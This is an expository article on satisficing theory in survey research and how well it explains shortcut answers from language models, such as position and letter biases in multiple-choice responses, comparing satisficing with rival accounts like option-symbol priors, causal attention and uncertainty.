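# Satisficing theory as an account of shortcut answers in language models

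## Satisficing in survey research

Satisficing theory tries to explain why people often answer survey questions less well than they could. A good answer takes mental work. According to the theory, respondents who find that work hard, or see little reason to do it, settle for an answer that is good enough. They may choose the first option on a list too often, agree too readily with whatever statement they are given, or give the same rating many times in a row. Survey researchers have used the theory since 1987 to predict where these patterns will appear, and it is now also a candidate explanation for similar patterns in language models' answers.

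### From Simon to the survey interview

Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, coined the word "satisficing" in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice". Simon doubted that people and firms choose by comparing every option and taking the best, since they seldom have the information or the time. More often, on Simon's account, a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options as they come up and takes the first that reaches it. If none does, the person eventually lowers the level. A satisficer with aspiration level A accepts any option s whose value U(s) is at least A, while an optimizer accepts only an option with the highest possible U(s). The best option is normally among those the satisficer would accept, so satisficing need not produce a bad choice. But when several options reach the aspiration level, the choice depends on the order in which the person meets them.

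Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to survey research. They pointed out that interviewers ask for a lot and offer little in return. Respondents have to recall how often they saw a doctor last year, give considered opinions on a series of political controversies, or sum up the ups and downs of their lives as one point on a scale. Some people make the effort out of altruism or because they enjoy expressing themselves, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that these motives fade early in the interview. Krosnick set out the full theory in a 1991 article.

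Describing what a respondent leaves out requires an account of what a complete answer involves. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. A careful respondent who is asked "Should the government spend more on railways, less, or about the same as now?" works out what the question is about (do trams count?), recalls relevant beliefs and feelings (late trains, last year's tax bill), combines them into a judgement, and matches that judgement to one of the options. In survey research, optimizing means carrying out all four steps with care.

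Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through every step of answering but does so carelessly, perhaps recalling only the most recent relevant event and choosing the first option that seems to fit. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips recall and judgement and looks for an answer that will merely sound reasonable. The line between the two is not sharp. Robling, Ingledew and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services*, describe optimizing and satisficing as the ends of a single continuum of thoroughness.

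### The signatures

Researchers can't observe a respondent skipping a step, so they infer it from signatures, the response patterns they read as signs of satisficing. The examples below are invented, but the patterns are from Krosnick's list.

| Signature | Degree | Example question | What a satisficing respondent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Weak | On a printed card: "Which matters most in a job: pay, security, interest or hours?" | Chooses pay, the first option that will do |
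| Recency | Weak | By telephone: "Which should the city repair first, roads or schools?" | Chooses schools, the last option heard |
| Acquiescence | Weak | "Do you agree or disagree that most politicians can be trusted?" | Agrees, and would agree with the opposite too |
| Non-differentiation | Strong | "How important is each of these ten qualities in a friend, from 1 to 5?" | Rates all ten at 4 |
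| Saying "don't know" | Strong | "Do you favour or oppose the new trade agreement, or don't you know?" | Says "don't know" to avoid forming a view |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | "Should divorce be easier, harder, or stay as it is?" | Chooses "stay as it is" |
| Mental coin-flipping | Strong | "Is the mayor doing a good job or a poor one?" | Picks at random |

The direction of order effects depends on the medium. On a card or a screen, the reader starts at the top and can stop at the first acceptable option, so the theory predicts primacy. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, it predicts recency. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, explain that the second option interrupts the listener's thinking about the first, but nothing interrupts their thinking about the second. A person who mainly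 looks for reasons to accept the option they are considering will therefore tend to accept the second.

Straightlining is the extreme case of non-differentiation, in which a respondent gives every item the same rating. Later researchers have added other signs of satisficing, the most common of which are skipped questions and midpoint answers ("neither agree nor disagree").

None of these signs proves that a particular respondent is satisficing. A person may sincerely think all ten qualities are equally important, or may not know about the trade agreement. Researchers therefore compare groups, for instance by reversing the order of the options for a random half of the sample. To detect acquiescence, they can add a reverse-keyed item, in which agreement means the opposite of agreement with the other items. If someone agrees both that most politicians can be trusted and that most cannot, the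 answers don't show what that person thinks of politicians.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

In Krosnick's theory, satisficing depends on the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation. Difficulty can arise at any of the four steps of answering: the wording may be hard to understand, the memory search may be long, the considerations may be hard to combine, or none of the options may fit the judgement well. Ability is skill at retrieving information and integrating it into a judgement that one can put into words. Most researchers use years of schooling as a stand-in for it. Motivation depends on such things as how much the topic matters to the respondent, whether the respondent thinks the survey is worthwhile, and how the interviewer behaves. It presumably falls as the interview goes on.

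Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of the research, give Krosnick's formula as

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 (\text{task difficulty})}{a_2 (\text{ability}) \times a_3 (\text{motivation})}$$

where the a's are weights. Taken literally, this cannot be a probability, because the ratio has no upper limit. The three weights also collapse into a single constant, a₁/(a₂a₃), so no data could tell them apart. It makes more sense to read the formula as a claim about shape. Ability and motivation divide the effect of difficulty; they do not just subtract from it. Krosnick allowed that the effects might simply add up, but thought a multiplicative relation more likely.

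In data, that would show up as an interaction, meaning the size of one predictor's effect depends on the level of another. Suppose able respondents satisfice on 10% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and less able respondents satisfice on 20% of easy ones. The less able will then satisfice on 30% of hard questions if the effects add, or 40% if they multiply, and the extra ten percentage points are the interaction.

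Whether an interaction appears depends on the scale of measurement. In the multiplicative case, difficulty doubles the rate of satisficing in both groups, so an analyst who works with the logarithm of the rate will find two separate effects and no interaction. Logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, uses log odds, which behave much like the logarithm of the rate when satisficing is rare. A researcher who uses it could therefore find no interaction in data that follow Krosnick's formula exactly.

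### The 1980 General Social Survey

Krosnick and Alwin tested their idea on data from the 1980 General Social Survey, part of a long-running study of American adults, for which interviewers visited 1,468 people. A random third of these respondents looked at a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have, among them good manners, honesty, obedience, self-control and an interest in how and why things happen, and rated each on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Since every quality is desirable, Krosnick and Alwin expected satisficers to rate them all alike and near the top.

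Of the respondents, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. Krosnick and Alwin measured differentiation as the variance of each person's 13 ratings. It rose with education (r = .25), from .32 among people who had not finished high school to .63 among college graduates. This fits the prediction about ability, but the link is modest, since education accounts for about 6% of the variation in this measure.

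The evidence for motivation was weaker. Krosnick and Alwin used parenthood as a proxy, reasoning that parents care more about the qualities of children and have thought about them more. Its correlation with rating variance was −.07, which was indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 468. Variance is highest when a respondent puts half the items at the top of the scale and half at the bottom, which doesn't require fine distinctions, so a footnote reports a second index, one minus the sum of the squared shares of items at each scale point. This index is zero for a straightliner and close to .8 for someone who spreads the items evenly over all five points. Parents averaged .43 and non-parents .48, a significant difference in the opposite direction from the prediction, and it remained after controlling for education. Krosnick and Alwin suggested that parenthood might be too crude a measure,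 or that people with strong feelings about a subject sort it into fewer categories. Both explanations are possible, but the study's only test of motivation still did not support the prediction.

Krosnick and Alwin also tested whether satisficers distort the conclusions that researchers draw. Researchers who had parents rank such qualities had found that parents who valued conformity (manners, obedience) cared less about self-direction (judgement, curiosity). In the 1980 ratings, the two sets of values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.12. Krosnick and Alwin then removed non-differentiators in stages, beginning with the straightliners and ending with everyone who had rated eight or more qualities alike. By the last stage, the correlation was −.47, much closer to the findings from rankings.

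Removing the straightliners, who are the clearest suspects, left the correlation at −.12. It changed only as Krosnick and Alwin removed people who had made some distinctions, and they had dropped more than 42% of the sample by the time it reached −.47. This kind of selection can produce a negative correlation without any satisficing, because keeping only people whose ratings vary a lot tends to keep those who are high on one set of values and low on the other. Krosnick and Alwin did check that the spread of the underlying values had not grown, which rules out the simplest version of this problem, but the check cannot show that the people they dropped were careless rather than sincere. Rankings are also not a neutral benchmark, because one quality can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

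Still, satisficing can distort results. Krosnick and Alwin recount an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked whether Russian leaders truly wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations truly wanted peace with Israel. Answers to the two questions were strongly correlated when the interviewer did not offer "no opinion" as a choice. When the interviewer did offer it, the correlation vanished among those who still gave an opinion. The amount of damage seems to vary between surveys. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) examined a survey of 409,721 American schoolchildren and found that satisficing was common but affected data quality less than they had expected.

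### How the predictions have held up

Roberts and colleagues collected 141 journal articles, published between 1987 and 2015, that compared answer quality between groups in ways relevant to the theory. Task difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it (74%), motivation in 39 of 57 (68%) and ability in 39 of 64 (61%). These counts include significant effects of any size and in either direction. The results look less consistent when they are sorted by signature and direction.

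| Signature | Articles | With an effect as predicted | With an effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy and recency | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Midpoint answers | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Non-differentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |

The results mostly support the theory's predictions about order effects and "don't know" answers. For acquiescence and non-differentiation, the results are split close to evenly, which is awkward for the theory because Krosnick and Alwin based their original case on non-differentiation. Roberts and colleagues attribute the split partly to the many ways researchers construct these measures. They also warn that journals may favour positive results and that some of the articles were never intended as tests of the theory. When a prediction failed, researchers tended to conclude that satisficing was absent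 from their survey, not that the theory was wrong, and Roberts and colleagues found little interest in trying to falsify it.

Of the 141 articles, 64 studied more than one kind of predictor and so could have tested for interactions. Half of these reported a significant one. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, put the rate at only one in five, but that is roughly the share among all 141 articles, more than half of which could not have found an interaction because they studied a single kind of predictor. Half is a middling result for a claim central to Krosnick's formula, and it is hard to interpret because Roberts and colleagues did not code whether each analysis used percentages or log odds.

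Holbrook and colleagues provide the best single demonstration of an interaction. They pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys conducted from 1995 to 2000. In each, interviewers read two options in one order to a random half of the sample and in the reverse order to the rest. An option gained 2.19 percentage points on average from coming last. Significant recency effects appeared in 19.2% of the experiments and significant primacy effects in 1.8%, while 79% showed neither. Recency was stronger for questions with more sentences, longer sentences and longer words, and this effect of difficulty was largest among the least educated respondents, as the formula implies. Recency was also stronger late in the interview, when motivation has presumably dropped.

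Order effects are an imperfect measure of effort, because some of what Holbrook and colleagues found has more to do with timing. Questions that begin "Which of the following..." make the listener wait for the whole list, and they produced stronger recency effects. "How do you feel about the president? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so some listeners start forming an answer before they have heard any option. Recordings of the interviews showed patterns of pausing that help explain the difference.

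Weak measures of ability may account for part of the theory's mixed record. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith found that 59 of the 64 articles on ability relied on proxies such as schooling or age. They instead used a British household survey that tested 36,817 people directly, asking them to recall ten words, subtract sevens, name animals within a time limit and solve number problems. They then identified the respondents in the top tenth for each of three shortcuts. After controls for education, age, sex and interest in politics, each extra unit on their ability scale lowered the odds of being in the top tenth by about a third for "don't know" answers, about a quarter for midpoint answers and only 8% for straightlining.

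Sturgis and Brunton-Smith used personality as a measure of motivation, expecting conscientious and agreeable people to take more care. On the whole they did, both in the household survey and in an online panel of about 25,000, although the results for "don't know" answers were weak. Part of this link may be an artefact, because the personality scores also come from rating scales. The average respondent in the household survey scored 5.5 out of 7 on conscientiousness. Somebody who ticks the middle of every scale scores 4 and so counts as unusually careless, whatever their character. The personality effects in that survey were largest for midpoint answers, which perhaps supports this explanation.

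If satisficing is a single tendency, people who show one sign of it should also show the others. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith's results are an indirect test of this, and they are mixed. In the household survey, people with low ability or little interest in politics were more likely to straightline, answer "don't know" and choose midpoints. Older people in that survey straightlined slightly more but gave fewer "don't know" and midpoint answers, and in the online panel they straightlined less. Agreeable people straightlined less and chose fewer midpoints, but said "don't know" about as often as anyone else. A shared tendency probably exists, but each behavior also has its own causes, so researchers cannot use one to measure the others.

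### Rival readings

Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged from the start that some of these patterns might come from wanting to meet the interviewer's expectations or look good. Acquiescence is the obvious case, since contradicting a stranger can feel rude, and people differ by temperament and culture in how readily they agree. Robling and colleagues accordingly treat acquiescence and impression management as separate from satisficing. An interviewer's presence should increase agreement if politeness drives it, but should reduce agreement if satisficing does, since satisficing theorists usually assume that an interviewer keeps respondents motivated.

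Another objection is that respondents who react to the form of a question may be paying close attention. Schwarz and colleagues (1990), in *Response alternatives*, question the assumption that answer options only measure, and consider what respondents might learn from them. People in conversation assume that a speaker's choice of words is relevant. Respondents can likewise infer from a list of frequencies what the researcher regards as usual, and may adjust their answers to fit. This sensitivity to format should be at least as strong in careful respondents as in careless ones, whereas satisficing theory predicts that it will be stronger in careless ones.

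Zaller and Feldman (1992) challenge the more basic assumption that respondents have a best answer in memory. They argue that most people have no settled attitude on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. If so, searching memory harder would only turn up a different sample of considerations. Repeated interviews lend this view some support. King and Jenke (2026) report that about 25% of respondents change their answer when asked the same two-option question again, compared with the 50% who would change if everyone tossed a coin. They say the 25% figure has held for 75 years.

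However, that 25% is consistent with both accounts. It would occur if half the respondents tossed coins and the other half never changed their answers, which would be widespread strong satisficing. It would also occur if every respondent made the same effort, leaned towards one option and chose it 85% of the time. Distinguishing between these cases requires more than two interviews, or separate evidence of how carefully each person answered. Trap questions, which instruct the respondent to tick a particular box, provide such evidence, and Roberts and colleagues report that removing respondents who fail them can make estimates more reliable. Few of the studies in their review used trap questions.

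Finally, some respondents have a stable response style, a habit of using a scale in a certain way whatever the items are about. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* (Alagöz, Meiser and Khorramdel, 2025) presents a statistical model of this habit. The model splits an answer on a four-point scale into two decisions, whether to agree or disagree and whether to choose the extreme option. The first decision depends only on the person's actual level of the trait. The second depends on both the trait and a preference for extreme answers, and the weights of the two can differ between groups of respondents. Applied to real questionnaire data, the model identified two groups. In one, the choice between moderate and extreme answers mainly followed the trait, while in the other it mainly followed response style.

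Alagöz and colleagues see response style as compatible with satisficing. In their view, a respondent who wants to save effort falls back on a habitual style, which would explain why low-effort answers can look so consistent across questionnaires. The claim is plausible, but consistency alone cannot establish it, because a habit unrelated to effort would be just as consistent. Better evidence would be that people rely on their style more when questions get harder or the interview gets longer.

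All these accounts leave open whether respondents choose to satisfice. Krosnick wrote as if they do, describing people who compromise their standards to save energy. Roberts and colleagues point out that psychologists who separate slow, effortful thinking from fast, automatic thinking would expect people to take many shortcuts without deciding to. They also note that very few of the 141 articles discuss how much control respondents have over satisficing.

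## What effort could mean for a language model

Satisficing theory describes respondents who do less work than they could. Applying it to a language model therefore requires saying what work the model does when it answers a question, and whether it could have done more.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is a forward pass through the same stack of layers. The computation in a pass grows with the length of the text, but not with the difficulty of the question. If an easy question about capital cities and a hard one about tax law are equally long, they take the same number of operations per token.

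A model can therefore put more computation into an answer only by producing more tokens first. It does this in chain-of-thought, where it writes out reasoning before its answer and each later pass can draw on everything the earlier ones wrote. Developers now train models to reason this way and let users adjust how much they reason. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", and its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Effort* describes the company's setting as a signal to the model, not a strict budget. It warns that at the lowest level one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long tasks.

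Skipping a check is a lot like satisficing. But many experiments on survey-style answers use multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, so a shortcut saves no effort. A model that always picks "A" does as much computation as one whose answer depends on all four options.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) compared small language models with copies whose weights, the numbers learned in training, they had rounded to save memory. One question asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure. They rotated the four options so that each appeared once under each letter. The original model chose the flashlights and batteries every time, while the rounded copy always chose whatever was under A.

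In a person, that would look like strong satisficing. Yet the rounded copy did the same amount of computation, since Khan and colleagues only simulated the memory saving, and its probabilities still reflected the content. Averaged over the four orders, it gave flashlights a probability of 0.38 and the next option 0.24. Khan and colleagues chose this question because it shows the pattern clearly, but the preference for certain letters also grew across 1,200 questions. The share of answers that would have to change for each letter to be chosen equally often rose from 15% to 53%. Random noise of the same size gave 15% in one trial and 37% in another, so the effect of damaging a model is erratic. Still, the experiment shows that a strong preference for one position can appear without any change in motive.

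### Stand-ins for effort, difficulty, ability and motivation

The obvious proxy for effort is the number of reasoning tokens. The best argument for it is that models tend to use more of them on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an experiment by de Varda and colleagues in which chain-of-thought length correlated with average human response times at between .34 and .89 across seven reasoning tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that two open models from OpenAI used more tokens to add three numbers than to add two, just as people take longer to add three. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, found no consistent link between reasoning tokens and human response times when the tasks involved made-up words. Critics have also pointed to long stretches of reasoning about 2 + 2, which suggests that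 some of the length is habit.

Difficulty can be estimated from measures such as the length of the question, the time people need to answer it, the model's error rate, or the gap in probability between the model's two leading options. The last measure is nearly circular. If two options are almost tied, any small influence will change the answer, so unstable answers to questions that are "difficult" in this sense are to be expected. Measures that don't depend on the model's answers, such as those based on the question's wording, give a fairer test.

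Researchers can use a model's size or its score on other tests as a measure of ability. Size has much the same weakness as years of schooling, because large and small models differ in more than skill. For instance, larger models also follow formatting instructions better, which alone can make their answers look more consistent.

Motivation is the hardest of the theory's causes of effort to apply to a language model. Survey respondents tire as an interview goes on, but a model doesn't. Its weights are the same at the hundredth question as at the first, and only the text in front of it has changed. If that text includes 99 ratings of 4, another 4 may be the most probable continuation. A prompt can say that the survey is important or promise a reward, but if the answers change, the model might only be following an instruction. The effort setting isn't motivation either, because it lets someone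 outside the model adjust effort more or less directly, whereas motivation is one of the causes of effort in the theory. An experiment that varies the setting can show that effort affects the answers without showing that the model had any reason to save effort.

### Li's test on text labels

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied satisficing theory to models that label text for social scientists. Li suspected that models, like hurried survey respondents, fall back on frequent patterns instead of using the content. Li tested this on 816 biomedical papers that experts had sorted by their main contribution: 645 new findings, 109 technical advances and 62 interesting hypotheses. Three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (weights), read each abstract and chose category A, B or C.

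Li then changed the question in three ways, all borrowed from survey design. Option randomization kept the letters in order but shuffled the categories assigned to them. Position randomization shuffled whole lines, so each category kept its letter but its place in the list could change. Reverse validation, modelled on reverse-keyed survey items, asked which categories were *not* the paper's main contribution and offered pairs of categories as answers.

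The 8B model's flip rate, the share of items on which its label changed, ranged from 10.5% to 25.4% depending on the intervention. The 405B model's labels changed less often, but its average flip rate was still above 5%.

Li also built a score for single labels. The model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each category, and Li rescaled the k "yes" probabilities to add up to 1 and measured their distance from an even split:

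$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log\left(\frac{p_i}{1/k}\right)$$

With three categories, R is 0 when all are equally probable and about 1.1 when one has all the probability. Li treats a label as unreliable if its R is 0.36 or lower, which is roughly the value for a split of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. By that standard, 45.8% of the 8B model's labels were unreliable, against 9.7% for the 70B model and 5.0% for the 405B model.

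According to the paper's abstract, about half of the "correct" labels in rare categories were unreliable. Li's breakdown by category, which counts right and wrong labels together, shows a similarly high rate only for the smallest model. In the rarest category, interesting hypotheses, the 8B model's labels were unreliable for 59.7% of the 62 papers, compared with 12.9% (8 papers) for the 70B model and 16.1% (10 papers) for the 405B model.

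A model can label consistently without reading carefully. Among the interesting hypotheses, labels that changed were often more accurate than labels that stayed the same. This makes sense if the models lean towards the most common category. A model that ignored the abstracts and called every paper a new finding would be right 79% of the time and would never change its labels under the first two interventions.

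The instability can also affect research that uses the labels. With the 70B model's original labels, technical advances received significantly fewer citations than new findings (coefficient of −0.446 on the log scale). With the labels from the reversed question, the coefficient was −0.071 and no longer significant.

Li's method is useful for finding unreliable labels, but it is a weak test of satisficing. Li limited every answer to one token and always took the most probable one, so effort could not vary, and nothing in the design changed motivation. The instability in rare categories fits the theory if those papers are harder to classify, but a default towards the most common label would also produce it. The reversed question is also harder, and a model might handle the "not" incorrectly.

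### First tokens and written answers

Another problem with single-token answers is that they may not match what the model would write. Many researchers take whichever of "A", "B", "C" and so on has the highest probability as the first token, without letting the model write anything.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token choices with written answers from six models, using 414 opinion questions from American surveys. The two disagreed on 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Some models began with "Sure" or declined to answer, so the first token was a poor guide to what followed. When the prompt included a sample answer that happened to be "C", the largest model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options,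 written answers were more consistent than first-token choices in five of the six models.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, using ten open models and eight methods of getting an answer. They checked whether a model gave the same answer when the options were in reverse order or had letters attached. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, first-token probabilities from the larger models scored 0.27. The score was 0.74 when the models had to write out one of the permitted answers, and 0.69 when they were asked to reason before answering.

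Most of the improvement came from changing how the researchers collected the answer, without asking the model for extra reasoning. An order effect in first-token probabilities may be partly an artefact of the method, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of carelessness without checking the written answers.

### Rival explanations

**An option-symbol prior.** A model may favour a label such as "A" whatever option the label carries. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found such preferences in most of them, though not for the same letters. One Llama model scored 53.1% on a standard exam, 68.2% when every correct answer was at A and 41.2% when every correct answer was at D. Zheng and colleagues propose that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

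$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option at that letter})$$

To separate letters from positions, they measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they put the letters in a scrambled order, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option. Chain-of-thought reduced it only to 4.5. Position still mattered in some of the other models, with no consistent pattern. By contrast, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that on legal questions the preference depended mainly on position and only secondarily on the label. Li's first two interventions could help distinguish the two effects, because a pure preference for the letter A causes flips when the categories change letters,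 but none when each category keeps its letter and only the lines move.

Most language models use causal attention, which means that they process each token in light of earlier tokens only. When a model reads option D, it can use A, B and C, but it processed A without seeing the other three. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested the effect of order on 21 models by putting a reading-comprehension passage either before or after the question and options. Accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, which was hardly better than leaving the passage out. In models that read in both directions, the gap almost disappeared. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Chain-of-thought cut the gap from 14.72 points to 7.47, presumably because the model could go back over the options with the passage in view.

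Ok and Lee's experiment concerns the order of the passage and options, so it supports an asymmetry among the options only by analogy. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result: causal attention alone gives early tokens more influence as the number of layers grows, until the first token dominates. Mechanisms that encode the distance between tokens instead increase the influence of nearby text, so the net effect could be primacy or recency. The first token of a prompt is also usually part of the instructions, so the theorem doesn't directly predict a preference for the first option.

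**Imitation.** Models learn from human text, some of which shows how people answer questionnaires. A model that predicts such text well should reproduce people's shortcuts along with their opinions. If the prompt describes a person with little schooling, good imitation might even produce more shortcuts on hard questions, as Krosnick's formula implies, without saving the model any effort. The main problem with this account is that models often don't show the human patterns. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a test of nine models by Tjuatja and colleagues that mostly failed to find them, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that models lean towards "no" in English where people lean towards "yes".

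**Habits from post-training.** After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. If raters like agreement or caution, the model will produce more of both. Some of these habits look like satisficing. The smallest Llama 2 model in Wang and colleagues' experiment refused to answer 51.4% of the opinion questions and every question in the "moral scenarios" part of an exam. A survey researcher might record these refusals as "don't know" answers, but the cause was safety training, which responds to a question's topic, not its difficulty.

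A model may simply be uncertain, with little basis for choosing between two options however much it computes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found that answers change with the order of the options mainly when the two leading options are close, and that the changing answers lean towards the letters the model's option-symbol prior favours. Uncertainty can also produce uniform ratings. Suppose a model gives each of ten items a 40% probability of a 4, and 30% each of a 3 and a 5. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model straightlines, giving ten 4s. If the software instead draws at random for each item separately, with the model in the same state, ten identical ratings will come up only about once in 8,600 attempts.

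### What each account predicts

Together, these explanations can predict much the same behaviour as satisficing. A model might have a prior of 60% for A and 40% for B on a two-option question. On an easy question, its reading of the content favours the right option by 90 to 10, and under Zheng and colleagues' formula it chooses that option in either position. On a hard question, the content favours the right option by only 55 to 45. The right option still wins at A, by 0.33 to 0.18 before rescaling, but loses at B, by 0.22 to 0.27. The model therefore chooses A in both orders, showing primacy on the hard question but not on the easy one. A more able model, with a clearer reading of the content, would show less primacy. Satisficing theory makes the same predictions about difficulty and ability, but this example does not involve effort.

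Evidence from longer lists is just as ambiguous. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift towards the start of the list as the number of options grows, even though the correct answers are spread evenly. A satisficer would produce this pattern by stopping at the first acceptable option. But a longer list also makes a model less certain, so any existing bias towards early text is more likely to decide the answer.

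The table lists what each account predicts when its mechanism acts alone. Some entries are inferred from the mechanism because not every account has a worked-out theory.

| Account | Order effects | Agreement | Uniform ratings | Harder questions | Incentives | Added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Primacy in written lists | Agrees with a statement and its opposite | One acceptable rating for every item | More of every signature, above all in weaker models | Fewer signatures, through more reasoning | Fewer signatures |
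| Option-symbol prior | Follow the label, not the place | Only if "agree" or its label is a favoured token | A favoured number keeps coming up | Larger effects, as content counts for less | No change | Helps only if it makes the content clearer |
| Asymmetry of reading | Follow the place, in either direction | No lean | Later ratings may depend on earlier ones | Larger effects with longer material | No change | Smaller effects, as the model rereads the options |
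| Imitation | As in people | As in people | As in people | As in the people imitated | Change if the prompt implies a keener respondent | No clear prediction |
| Post-training habits | No clear prediction | Depends on what raters rewarded | Cautious ratings on sensitive topics | Topic matters more than difficulty | Change if training rewarded following such prompts | May repeat the habit at greater length |
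| Plain uncertainty | Answers change, with no lean | Inconsistent, with no lean | Likely if the software takes the top token | More changes | No change | Fewer changes if it settles the question |

In each of the first three columns, a signature that fits satisficing also fits at least one rival account. The columns for difficulty and added reasoning do little better at distinguishing the accounts. Incentives separate them more clearly, but a model can respond to a promised reward because it is imitating a more motivated respondent or following an instruction. Satisficing requires that the incentive lead to more reasoning and that the extra reasoning remove the signature. To test that, an experiment has to measure reasoning separately from the answers and use questions on which the model is free to stop early.

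## Primacy and recency

Satisficing theory predicts primacy when people read the options and recency when they hear them. Neither case fits a language model well. A model receives its options as text, which suggests primacy, but it can't stop at the first acceptable option as a reader can, because it processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its answer. In that respect it is more like a listener, who has to hear the full list. But a listener has to remember the earlier options, while a model can still draw on every word of the prompt. Experiments therefore have to establish whether models favor earlier or later options.

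### Telling position from label

Researchers usually test for order effects by asking each question twice, with the options reversed the second time. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that change, shows how often the order matters but not which positions benefit. Positional skew shows this by measuring how unevenly the changed answers fall across the positions. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions in both orders and changes its answer on 20 of them. On each of those 20, it must have chosen the same position twice. If it chose the first position on 18 of them, it shows primacy. If it chose the first position on ten and the second on the other ten, the flip rate is still 20%, but the model favors neither position and may just be unsure.

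Reversing a longer list compares only its two ends. If being first adds 5 percentage points to an option's share and being last adds 10, a reversal will show only a net recency effect of 5 points. It will also miss any preference for the middle. Researchers can avoid both problems by rotating the options so that each one appears once in every position.

If the answer letters stay in alphabetical order, the first option is always A, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. Researchers have to shuffle the letters and the lines independently to separate the two. The table shows how three very simple models would answer a question about a person's sex.

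| Options as printed | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Male, B. Female | Male | Male | Male |
| A. Female, B. Male | Female | Female | Male |
| B. Male, A. Female | Female | Male | Male |
| B. Female, A. Male | Male | Female | Male |

The first two versions, which are all that many studies use, give identical results for the first two models.

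### The lean towards "A"

Early work on models' survey answers found that letters mattered a great deal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability of each letter as the first token of the answer. They then repeated this with the options in different orders, keeping the letters alphabetical, and measured how far the average probability of "A" exceeded an even share:

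$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where k is the number of options. Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training on instructions or human preferences did not remove it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the different orders, which cancels any preference for a letter or a position. The models that had only learned to predict text now divided their answers almost evenly between the options on every question. Americans split about evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The models split almost evenly on both. Models with further training departed more from an even split, though not consistently towards the census figures. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still nearer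 to an even split than to the census figures on 19 of the 25 questions.

A model that always answers "A" will show an even split after averaging, because each option appears at A equally often. An even split therefore does not mean that a model was undecided each time, but it does show that the content of the options had very little influence. In a person, that would suggest strong satisficing. But these questions are a poor test of effort, because they refer to "this person" without describing anyone. Using recall and judgement, the models could at best have worked out what is common in the population.

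In a follow-up experiment with several families of older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and lines separately. On most questions, every model had significant preferences for particular letters and particular positions, though letter preferences were more common. They suspected that "A" benefits from being a frequent first word in English sentences, so they replaced the label "B" with "I", which is even more frequent. The small models then preferred "I". When the labels were letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, letter preferences weakened somewhat and position preferences became much more common, so a strong letter preference can hide a position preference.

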